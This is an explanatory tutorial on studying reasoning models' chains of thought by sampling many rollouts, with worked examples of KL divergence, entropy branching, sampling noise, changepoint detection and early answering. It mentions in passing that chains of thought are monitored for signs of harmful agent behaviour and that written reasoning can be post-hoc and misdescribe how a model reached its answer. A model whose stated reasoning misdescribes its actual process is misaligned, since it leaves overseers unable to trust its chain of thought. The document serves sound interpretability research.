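# Interpreting the Reasoning of Chain-of-Thought Models Across Many Samples: Recurring Features and Causally Important Steps

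## Why one forward pass, or one chain of thought, is not enough

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In the chain of thought, the model works in ordinary language, restating the problem, planning, doing arithmetic and reconsidering earlier steps. People read it to find out why a model got something wrong, and safety researchers monitor it for signs that an AI agent is about to do harm. But if a user sends the same prompt again, the model writes a different chain of thought and sometimes reaches a different answer. Some researchers therefore sample hundreds of chains for the same prompt and compare their outcomes, instead of reading just one. Based on how these models produce text, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that interpretation from a single chain is "fundamentally inadequate".

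### How a reasoning model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass it takes in all the tokens so far, turns each into a long list of numbers, and transforms those numbers layer by layer. The numbers inside the network are its activations. Out of the last layer comes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

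p(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which the user sets. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 84% at temperature 0.6. As T approaches zero, the software picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The randomness comes from this draw, because the forward pass itself is deterministic apart from small numerical differences.

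A trace is one chain of thought sampled in this way, from the prompt through to the answer. A step is a piece of a trace, usually a sentence. A prefix is the prompt plus the trace up to a chosen point. Since each pass depends only on the text so far, a prefix fixes the probability of every continuation. A researcher can therefore feed the same prefix back in and have the model finish it repeatedly. Each finished continuation is a rollout, and rollouts that share a prefix and then differ are branches of that prefix. If 100 rollouts from a prefix end in one answer 63 times and another 37 times, the estimated outcome distribution at that point is 63% for the first answer and 37% for the second.

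### What the single-pass tools show

Most interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what happens inside a network, predate reasoning models and were designed for a single forward pass.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether the current sentence is a plan. If the probe succeeds on new data, the activations it reads contain that information, but the model may not use it.

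A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which match concepts people recognise. It gives a rough list of the features active while the model processes one token, but does not by itself show which of them affect the output.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs. If adding the "doubt" direction makes words that express doubt more probable, that direction can influence the next token, at least at the strength applied.

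*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for mapping a model's computation on a single prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, then graphs how the active features affect one another and, ultimately, one target token. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The paper tests such graphs by shifting the activations along a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts, which they mostly do.

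Circuit tracing holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, a method that aims to fill that gap but also extracts its circuits from a single forward pass. Understanding circuits also takes time. Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues developed circuit tracing, reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

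### Thousands of passes in a row

A reasoning trace takes many forward passes, one for each token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on hard mathematics problems, and the average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They consider the single-pass framework too fine-grained for a model that takes its own output as input. Conference slides on *Thought Branches* by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) list five difficulties: the computation is serial, random, discrete and non-differentiable, and the right unit of analysis is unclear.

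*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on how many elementary operations, each needing the result of the one before, can fit between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 at the maximum text length, and doubling that length adds only 20. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports an upper bound of 21,235 for a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, at 256,000 tokens. The depth a model uses in practice may be far lower. A computation that needs a chain longer than the upper bound has to pass through written tokens, because a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all of these models) has no other route from its late layers back to its early ones. A perfect circuit for the 3,000th token would therefore take the 2,999 earlier tokens as given and leave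 their origin unexplained.

Because tokens are sampled randomly, a complete explanation of why the model wrote one trace doesn't explain how it behaves on that prompt in general. Sampling also makes it harder to follow influence from one forward pass to the next, because each pass turns thousands of activations into a choice of one discrete token, and we can't tell from the text whether that token had a probability of 51% or 99%.

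Sampling is also a problem for the many attribution methods that use gradients to estimate how much a small change in an activation would change the output. A small change to the model's scores for the next token either leaves the sampled token the same or switches it to another, so there is no useful derivative at that step. Statistical methods can estimate how the average outcome responds to such a change, but the standard ones require sampling many traces, so the analyst still needs rollouts.

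Bogdan and colleagues use the sentence as their unit of analysis. They find it more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. In a plain-language post on the same work, Bogdan and Macar call this choice only a reasonable starting point.

### What a single trace leaves out

We could read the chain of thought instead of looking inside the network. It covers the whole computation, but it is only one sample and doesn't show what the model would have written otherwise.

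In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-3.5, an older model without reasoning training. For each question, they took one response and, at each token, sampled what would have followed if the model had chosen another likely token. On one trivia question, the most common answer among the branches was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, which is wrong. Somebody who read only the original response, which was decoded greedily, would have concluded that the model did not know the right answer, even though it was the most likely answer for the first 33 tokens.

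Studies that use greedy decoding to remove randomness cannot support claims about what a model usually does, because the greedy chain may not be typical. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), for example, analyses a single deterministic chain for each prompt. This suits its question of which parts of a given chain are enough to reach the answer.

Careful reading also doesn't reveal which steps in a trace affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stopped twice to check itself while solving a competition geometry problem, first questioning the problem setup and later the coordinates of one point. Both sentences read as routine self-checks. When the researchers sampled rollouts from before and after each one, they found that the first check had not changed the probability of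 the model's final answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, had raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Collecting more traces and counting how often a sentence accompanies an answer does not show whether the sentence affects the answer, unless one also resamples. Macar and colleagues had a model screen résumés and decide whether to offer an interview. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a decision against an interview 99% of the time, but its causal effect was minuscule because the preceding text had already determined the outcome.

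### The case for keeping the single-pass tools

Probes and circuits are still useful. Every token in a trace comes from a forward pass, and only looking inside that pass can explain why the model gave the token the probability it did. Resampling treats the network as a black box, so it can locate the sentence where the outcome shifts but can't explain what made that sentence likely. To find that out, a researcher has to examine the network's internals at that point, and resampling makes this much easier by showing which of 4,208 passes is worth hours of study.

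Once built, single-pass tools also take little compute to run. Drawing 100 rollouts at each sentence of a 144-sentence trace takes 14,400 rollouts, whereas a probe needs one pass over the text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) trained probes that read how far the model's answer has formed from the activations at a given step, so at least some information about the course of a whole trace is available at a single step.

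It is less clear how well the two levels agree. Macar and colleagues report in their slides that black-box and white-box methods converge on the same sentences. In the underlying study, sentences that drew more attention from later text did tend to have larger effects under resampling, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. Noise in the resampling estimates will have lowered that correlation somewhat. On present evidence, it seems safer to treat the levels as complementary than to substitute one for the other.

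### Recurrence and influence

Researchers who study many traces ask which steps recur and which steps change the outcome, and these two questions are easy to confuse.

In an invented example, a model must work out the price of an 80-euro coat after a shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts it by 25%. The right answer is 75 euros, because 80 rises to 100 and a quarter off 100 leaves 75, but a weak model often says 80. Suppose 20 of 100 traces reach the right answer, and two of the steps compare as follows.

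| Step | Traces with it | Right answers with it | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The coat starts at 80 euros." | 95 | 19 of 95 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| "The cut applies to the raised price." | 10 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 11 of 90 (12%) |

The opening remark appears in 95% of traces and, judging by these counts, makes no difference. The remark about the raised price is rare, and traces that contain it reach the right answer far more often (90% against 12%). This is only an association, because those traces may already have been more likely to succeed before the remark appeared. To test this, one can take a trace that contains the remark, cut it just before that point, and sample continuations. If half of the rollouts reach 75 euros when the model writes something else there, and 90% do when the remark stays in, then the remark raises the chance of a right answer by 40 percentage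 points. The rest of the gap between 90% and 12% was already present before the model wrote the remark.

Recurrence calls for a way to tell that two differently worded steps mean the same thing. The usual one starts from sentence embeddings: a separate network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, and places sentences of similar meaning close together. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

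cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Researchers choose the threshold above which two sentences count as similar. Bogdan and colleagues set it at the median over all sentence pairs in their data, about 0.8, so by construction half of all pairs count as different in meaning.

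Influence calls for a measure of how far apart two outcome distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all answers a, of P(a) × ln[P(a) ÷ Q(a)]

It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. For the coat, let P be the outcomes without the remark (50/50) and Q the outcomes with it (90/10):

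D(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

D(Q ‖ P) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

Two studies' figures are comparable only if both put the distributions in the same order. Bogdan and colleagues, and later Macar and colleagues, put the distribution without the step first, which here gives 0.51. In that order, the wrong answer contributes most to the sum because it is common without the remark and rare with it. If that answer had never appeared in the rollouts with the remark, Q would be zero for it and the divergence would be infinite, so analysts have to add a small amount to every count before computing the divergence.

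KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of a change. A remark that lowered the model's chance of success from 50% to 10% would score the same 0.51. When there are only two outcomes, the difference in probability does show the direction, and Macar and colleagues used it for the yes-or-no interview decisions.

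## Choosing prompts, units and sample sizes

Before sampling rollouts, a researcher has to choose a model, a set of prompts, a way to divide traces into steps and the number of rollouts for each step. Mistakes in these choices are hard to correct later. No step can appear to matter if every rollout ends in the same answer. Using too few rollouts will make several steps appear to matter by chance.

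### Access to the model

Resampling requires the raw trace and a model that will continue from any point in it. Several companies show users only a summary of their reasoning models' chain of thought, which is no use as a prefix because the model did not work from that text. Researchers therefore mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bogdan and colleagues used a DeepSeek model, and Du and colleagues used three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These are far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the findings may not carry over. *Forking Paths*, by Bigelow and colleagues, could use a commercial model only because OpenAI's completion interface for GPT-3.5 accepted partly written responses and returned the probabilities of likely next tokens.

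The same model should write both the trace and the rollouts, since a second model may have a different chance of success from the same prefix. The sampling settings should also stay fixed. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Du and colleagues used the same top-p but a temperature of 1.0, so the two studies would have measured different outcome distributions even on the same model.

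Rollouts also need enough tokens to finish. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) capped each continuation of a reasoning model at 1,536 tokens, and in one of their examples the apparent turning point is where continuations stop reaching an answer. Counting unfinished rollouts as a separate outcome is safer than dropping them, because dropping them changes every answer's share.

### Prompts whose outcome varies

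Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems and picked 10 that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each. On a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, no step can raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point, and most steps will leave it unchanged.

Du and colleagues found the expected pattern across six sets of mathematics problems. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. Nearly every response on AIME, a hard American competition, contained at least one such step. The share was lower on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The right difficulty depends on the model, and prompts that suit one model may be too easy for another. The share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step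 was 25% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 39% for the 8-billion one. Switching on the smallest model's long-reasoning mode raised this share from 24% to 61% on the three datasets where they tried it.

Ten attempts per problem give only a rough screen. A success rate of 25–75% means three to seven successes out of ten, and a problem with a true rate of 90% has a 7% chance of landing in that range. Of 1,000 such problems, about 70 would pass the screen. A second batch of attempts on the selected problems removes most of these easy problems.

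Keeping one correct and one incorrect trace per problem also overrepresents the rarer outcome. If the model solves a problem 75% of the time, incorrect traces are a quarter of its traces but half of the sample, so averages over the sample need reweighting to reflect the model's usual behaviour.

The outcome can also be a decision with no correct answer, such as the interview decisions in *Thought Branches*, as long as the model sometimes says yes and sometimes says no. Prompts chosen this way capture cases where the model is undecided, and its reasoning may matter much less on routine questions.

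### Where to cut the trace

Tokens are the smallest possible unit, and the only one that matches the model's individual sampling steps. But a trace contains thousands of tokens, and most only finish a word or phrase the model has already begun. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues sampled have about one sentence for every 30 tokens, and a reader can usually say what each sentence does. Splitting a trace into sentences takes some care, because a program that cuts at every full stop will break "9.8" in two.

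Chunks smaller than a sentence, such as single equations or clauses, are useful when one long sentence contains several operations. They are also easier to match between traces, which helps researchers cluster steps. But many of these chunks make no sense out of context.

Paragraphs are coherent units and take less compute to analyze, but opposite effects inside one can cancel out. If one sentence raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 90% and the next lowers it back to 50%, the paragraph has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues split responses at blank lines, which makes the unit depend on how the model formats its text. Responses had from dozens to over 100 of these steps with long reasoning switched off, and from hundreds to over 1,000 with it on. The researchers left out responses with more than 600 steps to save compute.

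To compare sentences across traces, Bogdan and colleagues adapted an earlier framework into eight categories and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each sentence. The invented examples below use the coat from the previous section, which costs 80 euros before a 25% rise and a 25% cut.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or interprets the problem | "The price goes up by 25% and then down by 25%." |
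| Plan generation | Chooses what to do next | "I'll apply the two changes one after the other." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula without calculating | "A 25% rise multiplies a price by 1.25." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates expressions | "80 × 1.25 = 100." |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, reconsiders or backtracks | "Wait, the cut may not cancel the rise." |
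| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | "So the raised price is 100 and the cut is 25." |
| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Let me check: 75 + 25 = 100, as it should." |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | "The coat now costs 75 euros." |

Active computation accounted for 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval for 20.1%, plan generation for 15.5% and uncertainty management for 14.0%. Problem setup (2.4%) and final answers (0.7%) were rare, so averages for those categories come from few sentences. The categories suit mathematics better than other tasks. For example, an agent that runs commands on a computer would need categories for actions and for reading their results.

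These labels describe what a sentence appears to do, and some are debatable. For example, a remark that begins with "Wait" may both express doubt and check a calculation. Two sentences with the same label can also differ greatly in effect, like the two self-checks in the geometry problem described earlier. The taxonomy is useful for averaging measured effects over similar sentences (plans and backtracking have high average effects in Bogdan and colleagues' resampling), but finding a particular sentence's effect still requires measuring it.

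### Branching at single tokens

The idea of measuring outcomes all along a response by resampling goes back to *Forking Paths* (December 2024). At every position of the greedily decoded response, called the base path, Bigelow and colleagues list up to ten alternative next tokens, keeping those with a probability of at least 5%, and sample 30 continuations from each. A second, cheaper model extracts the final answer from each continuation. The outcome distribution at position t is then a weighted average:

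o(t) = the sum, over the listed tokens w, of p(w) × o(t, w)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and o(t, w) is the distribution of answers after it. If one token has a probability of 70% and leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and another has a probability of 30% and leads to it 20% of the time, the chance of a right answer at that position is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. Without the weighting, an unlikely token would count as much as a likely one because both received 30 samples.

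To look for abrupt changes, the researchers reduce each distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the first token. A Bayesian model then fits the curve of distances with straight-line segments and allows sudden jumps between them. The researchers count a response as containing a change if at least one jump is more than nine times as probable as none under the model. This reduction loses some information because two quite different distributions can be equally far from the first one. It also produced false alarms on nearly flat curves, which they suppressed by tuning the model's noise setting and adding a little random noise to the data.

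They applied the method to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of responses with at least one change was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for MMLU (a multiple-choice test across many subjects), 27% for GSM8K and 0% for tracking whether a coin had been flipped.

Some changes happened where a reader would expect them. In one physics question, GPT-3.5 had written an equation that works out to the right answer, 8.9 m/s². For the first digit of the result, it then gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. The base path continued with "9.8", and nearly all continuations from there kept that wrong answer. Other changes were harder to explain. In a problem about electricity costs, the most common answer switched between two wrong answers, $3,528 and $504, depending on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

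A second test covers the alternatives that the base path did not take. At each position, the hazard h is the total probability of tokens that would have shifted the outcome distribution by more than a set distance. The chance of getting through the whole response without such a shift is, in the standard form,

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

With a hazard of 1% at each of 150 tokens, the survival S is 22%. (The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which would stay close to 1 for small hazards and does not fit its results.) Average survival ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. So even a response with no visible turning point may have had many points where it could have taken a different course. The two tests gave nearly uncorrelated results, and an analyst who runs only the first will not detect these points.

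Reasoning models write much longer responses than GPT-3.5, so they have far more room to correct an unlucky token. These survival rates therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for long traces.

### High-entropy tokens as a shortcut

Other researchers look for decision points without sampling from every position. They mostly rely on the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −(the sum, over all tokens, of p × log₂ p)

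Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 split gives about 0.08 bits. Calculating the entropy takes only one forward pass.

*Entropy-Aware Branching for Improved Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 spikes in uncertainty in small Llama models and found that 39 coincided with mistakes. When the models branched at such points and another model chose the best branch, accuracy rose by up to 4.6 percentage points. But the gain depends partly on the model that chooses, and the count of mistakes at spikes is hard to interpret without the rate of mistakes elsewhere.

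High entropy also doesn't guarantee that the choice of token matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which the model may give similar probabilities even though the rest of the reasoning will be the same either way. The paper uses entropy only to pick candidate positions, then tests each one by swapping the token and generating continuations. Conversely, many of the strongest turning points in *Forking Paths* were tokens the model had been confident about, and the probability of the token on the base path barely predicted whether it marked a change.

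Branching where a model is unsure nevertheless tends to select meaningful points in the reasoning. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that the most frequent forking tokens on AIME problems were variables, digits and operators, and that on the 2024 problems 83% of forking points fell inside or just after a key reasoning step. However, *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) finds that high-entropy tokens cluster in narrow stretches of a trace, so a method that branches at the few highest-entropy tokens keeps resampling the same spot. Choosing whole sentences by their entropy spread the branches more evenly, with only 12.9% of pairs of branching points lying within 5% of the trace's length of each other.

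It is therefore reasonable to sample rollouts at high-entropy positions first. A study that estimates how common decisive steps are also needs rollouts at low-entropy positions, or it will miss decisive tokens that the model predicted with high confidence.

### What resampling costs

*Forking Paths* used about a million tokens for each short base path, which cost roughly two dollars at GPT-3.5's prices. Reasoning traces cost far more to resample. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Rollouts that start later in the trace have less left to generate, so this estimate assumes an average continuation of half the trace, or 2,104 tokens.

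| Design for one trace | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rollouts at every fourth sentence | 720 | 1.5 million |
| 100 rollouts at every sentence | 14,400 | 30 million |
| 100 rollouts at every token | 420,800 | 885 million |

At 100 rollouts per sentence, 20 traces take about 600 million tokens. This total assumes that the rollouts drawn after one step are reused as the rollouts drawn before the next. Drawing them separately would double it. Storing the model's computations on a prefix also avoids repeating them for every rollout.

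Analysts can further reduce the number of rollouts by stopping once the model has converged. Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before convergence, which they defined as more than 98% of rollouts giving the same answer. Scanning coarsely and then sampling more closely around any apparent shift also requires fewer rollouts, but it can miss a rise and fall between two sampled points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy falls as the sampled positions get further apart. With 30 rollouts per position, the average error in the outcome distribution near turning points in a non-reasoning model rose from 0.067 at a spacing of 4 tokens to 0.159 at 16 tokens, where the analysis had in effect missed the turning point.

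### How noisy the estimates are

If n rollouts from a prefix reach an answer with true probability p, the standard error of the estimated share is

SE = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

With 100 rollouts and a success rate p near 50%, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.05. A step's effect is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07, and a 95% interval extends about 14 percentage points either way. A step that seems to raise the chance of success from 50% to 60% may therefore have had no effect. Halving the standard error requires four times as many rollouts.

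*Forking Fast* tests whether this formula describes real traces. Bigelow and colleagues drew 1,000 samples at each position for two questions and 200 for 100 others, then compared separate batches. The disagreement between batches shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, both for a non-reasoning model resampled at every token and for a reasoning model resampled at every sentence. With hundreds of samples, the jagged curves became smooth apart from a few sharp turns. Most of the ups and downs in a low-sample plot are therefore sampling noise rather than effects of a sentence's wording.

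Testing more steps produces more false positives. If an analyst tests 144 steps at the 5% level and none has any effect, about 7 will still look significant (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). Neighbouring tests share a batch of rollouts, so one unlucky batch can also create a false rise followed directly by a false fall, which looks just like an error and its correction.

Stricter thresholds reduce false positives but also exclude real effects. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two batches of 50 rollouts reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more when the starting probability is near 0.5. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each prefix, or about 119 million tokens for the 144-sentence trace.

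### Changepoint detection

Du and colleagues pool rollouts from neighbouring steps to estimate the probability of reaching the answer more precisely without sampling more. They assume that this probability jumps at a few steps and stays constant between them. If it is the same at 25 consecutive prefixes with 50 rollouts each, the analyst can estimate it from 1,250 rollouts instead of 50.

The algorithm they use, PELT (short for Pruned Exact Linear Time), finds the best division of a series into segments. Each segment has a binomial cost, which measures how badly a single constant probability fits its rollouts:

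cost = −[K × ln(K ÷ N) + (N − K) × ln(1 − K ÷ N)]

N is the number of rollouts in the segment, and K is the number of those that reach the answer. PELT minimises the sum of these costs plus a fixed penalty for each boundary, so it adds a boundary only if the fit improves by more than the penalty.

In an example with ten prefixes and 50 rollouts from each, 125 of the first 250 rollouts reach the answer (50%) and 175 of the last 250 do (70%). The negative log-likelihood is 336.5 with one segment and 173.3 + 152.7 = 326.0 with two. This reduction of 10.5 exceeds a penalty of 6, which Du and colleagues used for most of their data, so PELT keeps the boundary. If only 60% of the last 250 rollouts reached the answer, the reduction would be 2.5 and PELT would remove the boundary. With 25 prefixes on each side instead of five, the same rise from 50% to 60% would give a reduction of 12.6, and PELT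 would detect it.

The right penalty depends on trace length, since longer traces offer more chances for a false boundary. Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 flat series for each model and dataset and chose the smallest penalty that produced a boundary in no more than 2% of them.

A boundary shows that the probability changed, but the change may be too small to matter. The next test therefore requires at least a 95% posterior probability that the jump exceeds 0.1. (The posterior probability takes the data into account, starting here from the assumption that every probability is equally likely.) In the 50-to-70% example, the posterior probability is about 99%, so the step passes. An observed jump of exactly 0.1 would fail, because the true jump is about as likely to be below 0.1 as above it. Finally, the data must locate the jump at a single step. Of the 17,310 boundaries that PELT found, 10,061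 passed the size test and 7,563 also met this last condition.

Du and colleagues split each prefix's 50 rollouts into halves, selected steps on one half and re-tested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps selected by the changepoint procedure passed the re-test, compared with only 10–36% of those selected by testing each step separately. In simulations with a single clean jump of 0.2, the changepoint procedure found the exact step about 75% of the time, against roughly 40% for separate tests, and raised far fewer false alarms.

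Unlike the simulated series, real traces don't perfectly fit the assumption of level stretches. Du and colleagues found a significant trend in 11–15% of segments, where chance alone would give 5%. Gradual change causes the worst errors. When they simulated a smooth rise spread over five steps, the procedure attributed it to a single step 81% of the time. They estimate that only a few percent of series contain such ramps, but the share reached 13% for the model with long reasoning switched on. That model also reached its wrong answers gradually more than twice as often as suddenly. For reasoning traces, it is therefore worth plotting the raw estimates next to the fitted levels before naming a decisive step. The procedure also can't detect a step whose effect the next step immediately reverses, because every segment must cover at least two prefixes, but Du and colleagues found few such steps.

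*Forking Fast* relaxes the assumption by letting the estimate drift between jumps, which it finds with PELT. It averages nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight. For the reasoning model, this smoothing made 30 rollouts per sentence about as accurate as 93 unsmoothed ones, but it gave almost no gain at 100 rollouts. The smoothed estimates were slightly less accurate than the raw ones at the largest jumps, and the nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 48–64% of the time. An autonomous AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, which is another reason to repeat the comparison on one's own data.

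The same paper reports a bug that could affect anyone who runs these analyses in Python. The ruptures library silently replaces a user's cost function with least squares if the code doesn't define it as a subclass of BaseCost. In the paper's tests, deliberately using least squares made little difference to final accuracy but greatly changed the number of segments at a given penalty.

### Few traces or many

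Bogdan and colleagues' design implies 288,000 rollouts (20 traces of 144 sentences, with 100 rollouts per sentence). The same number would cover 2,000 traces of that length with one rollout per sentence. The first design is better for questions about particular steps, and the second for questions about kinds of step.

A single rollout gives almost no evidence about a particular step. Learning whether sentence 13 of a trace changed the answer requires a large batch of rollouts from just before it and another from just after it, or at least from points along the stretches on either side.

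For an average over many steps, such as the mean advantage of all planning sentences, spreading the rollouts out is more efficient. Suppose the true effects of planning sentences vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst measures m of them with n rollouts on each side, at probabilities near 50%. If the sentences are independent, the variance of the average is

(0.1² + 0.5 ÷ n) ÷ m

Running 100 rollouts at each of 100 sentences gives a standard error of 0.012. Running one rollout at each of 10,000 sentences uses the same total number of rollouts and reduces the standard error to 0.007. Sentences from one trace are not independent, and neither are traces from one prompt, so spreading rollouts over more sentences and traces helps even more in practice, if the extra traces come from new prompts.

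One rollout per step only works for measures that keep the sign of the change. If a step has no effect and the chance of success is 50%, a single rollout from before the step and one from after it will still disagree half the time, so the average absolute change would be 0.5. KL divergence is unusable for the same reason. The probability of success before a step is the average over all possible next steps, so the advantage averaged over those steps is exactly zero. A kind of step that helps as often as it hurts would therefore appear unimportant in a signed average. Two rollouts per prefix are enough to fix this, because they give two independent estimates of each step's effect. On average, the product of these estimates equals the squared effect, which is never negative and so can't cancel across steps.

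Du and colleagues used an intermediate design, with 50 rollouts per step on about 1,800 responses from each model with long reasoning switched off. They contrast this with an earlier method that used only eight rollouts to score steps for a training signal, where individual errors matter less.

A small team can start with a few rollouts per step on many traces, then spend most of its budget on the steps that stand out. The final estimate for those steps should use only fresh rollouts, since steps that stand out in a noisy scan do so partly by luck. When Du and colleagues re-measured the steps selected by separate tests, the effects shrank to 15–59% of their original size.

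## Stopping the trace early to see when the answer is settled

Resampling every sentence of an average trace takes about 30 million tokens, because each rollout has to finish the reasoning. Skipping the remaining reasoning and making the model answer straight away takes far fewer tokens, and shows how early in the trace the model could have given its final answer.

### Forcing an answer

The researcher cuts the trace after a step, closes the chain of thought and appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completes the phrase, and the researcher records the answer and its probability. A trace of 144 sentences can be cut at 145 points, including before the first sentence. If each answer is at most 64 tokens long, testing every point requires generating fewer than 10,000 tokens.

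The test goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who called it early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model without reasoning training and sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged only four sentences. They cut each chain off after every sentence, made the model answer, and checked whether that answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. They summarised each task by the area over the curve of matches, which is 0 if every truncated chain gives the same answer as the full chain and grows as more of them give a different one.

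The area was 0.44 for the algebra problems in AQuA, 0.12 for MMLU and 0.02 for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three tasks with the smallest areas. A large area did not always mean that reasoning helped much. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-largest area (0.26), but the chain improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

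Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model writes it after its conclusion is already fixed. They caution that post-hoc reasoning may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and that reasoning that does change the answer may misdescribe that process.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues applied the test to three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B A4B. They used two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They cut each trace after every sentence and sorted the cutting points into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without reasoning (p₀) and after the full trace (pₙ):

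τ = p₀ + ½ × (pₙ − p₀)

At or below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has a final guess if the forced answer matches the final one, and a mid-guess if it doesn't. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest one-step rise in confidence.

The table shows invented figures for the 80-euro coat, whose correct final price is 75 euros. Confidence is 0.40 without reasoning and 0.98 at the end, so the threshold is 0.69.

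| Trace cut after | Forced answer | Its probability | Probability of 75 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | No guess |
| "The price goes up by 25% and then down by 25%." | 80 | 0.82 | 0.08 | Mid-guess |
| "Wait, the cut may not cancel the rise." | 80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No guess |
| "80 × 1.25 = 100." | 75 | 0.58 | 0.58 | No guess |
| "The cut applies to the raised price." | 75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Final guess |
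| "A quarter of 100 is 25, so it costs 75 euros." | 75 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Final guess |

Anyone repeating the analysis should record both probability columns, because the paper is inconsistent about which one defines the boundary. Its main text defines confidence as the probability of whichever answer is most likely, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer. In the coat example, the first definition puts the boundary at the opening sentence, where the wrong answer's probability rises by 0.42, and the second puts it at the remark about the raised price, where the right answer's probability rises by 0.37.

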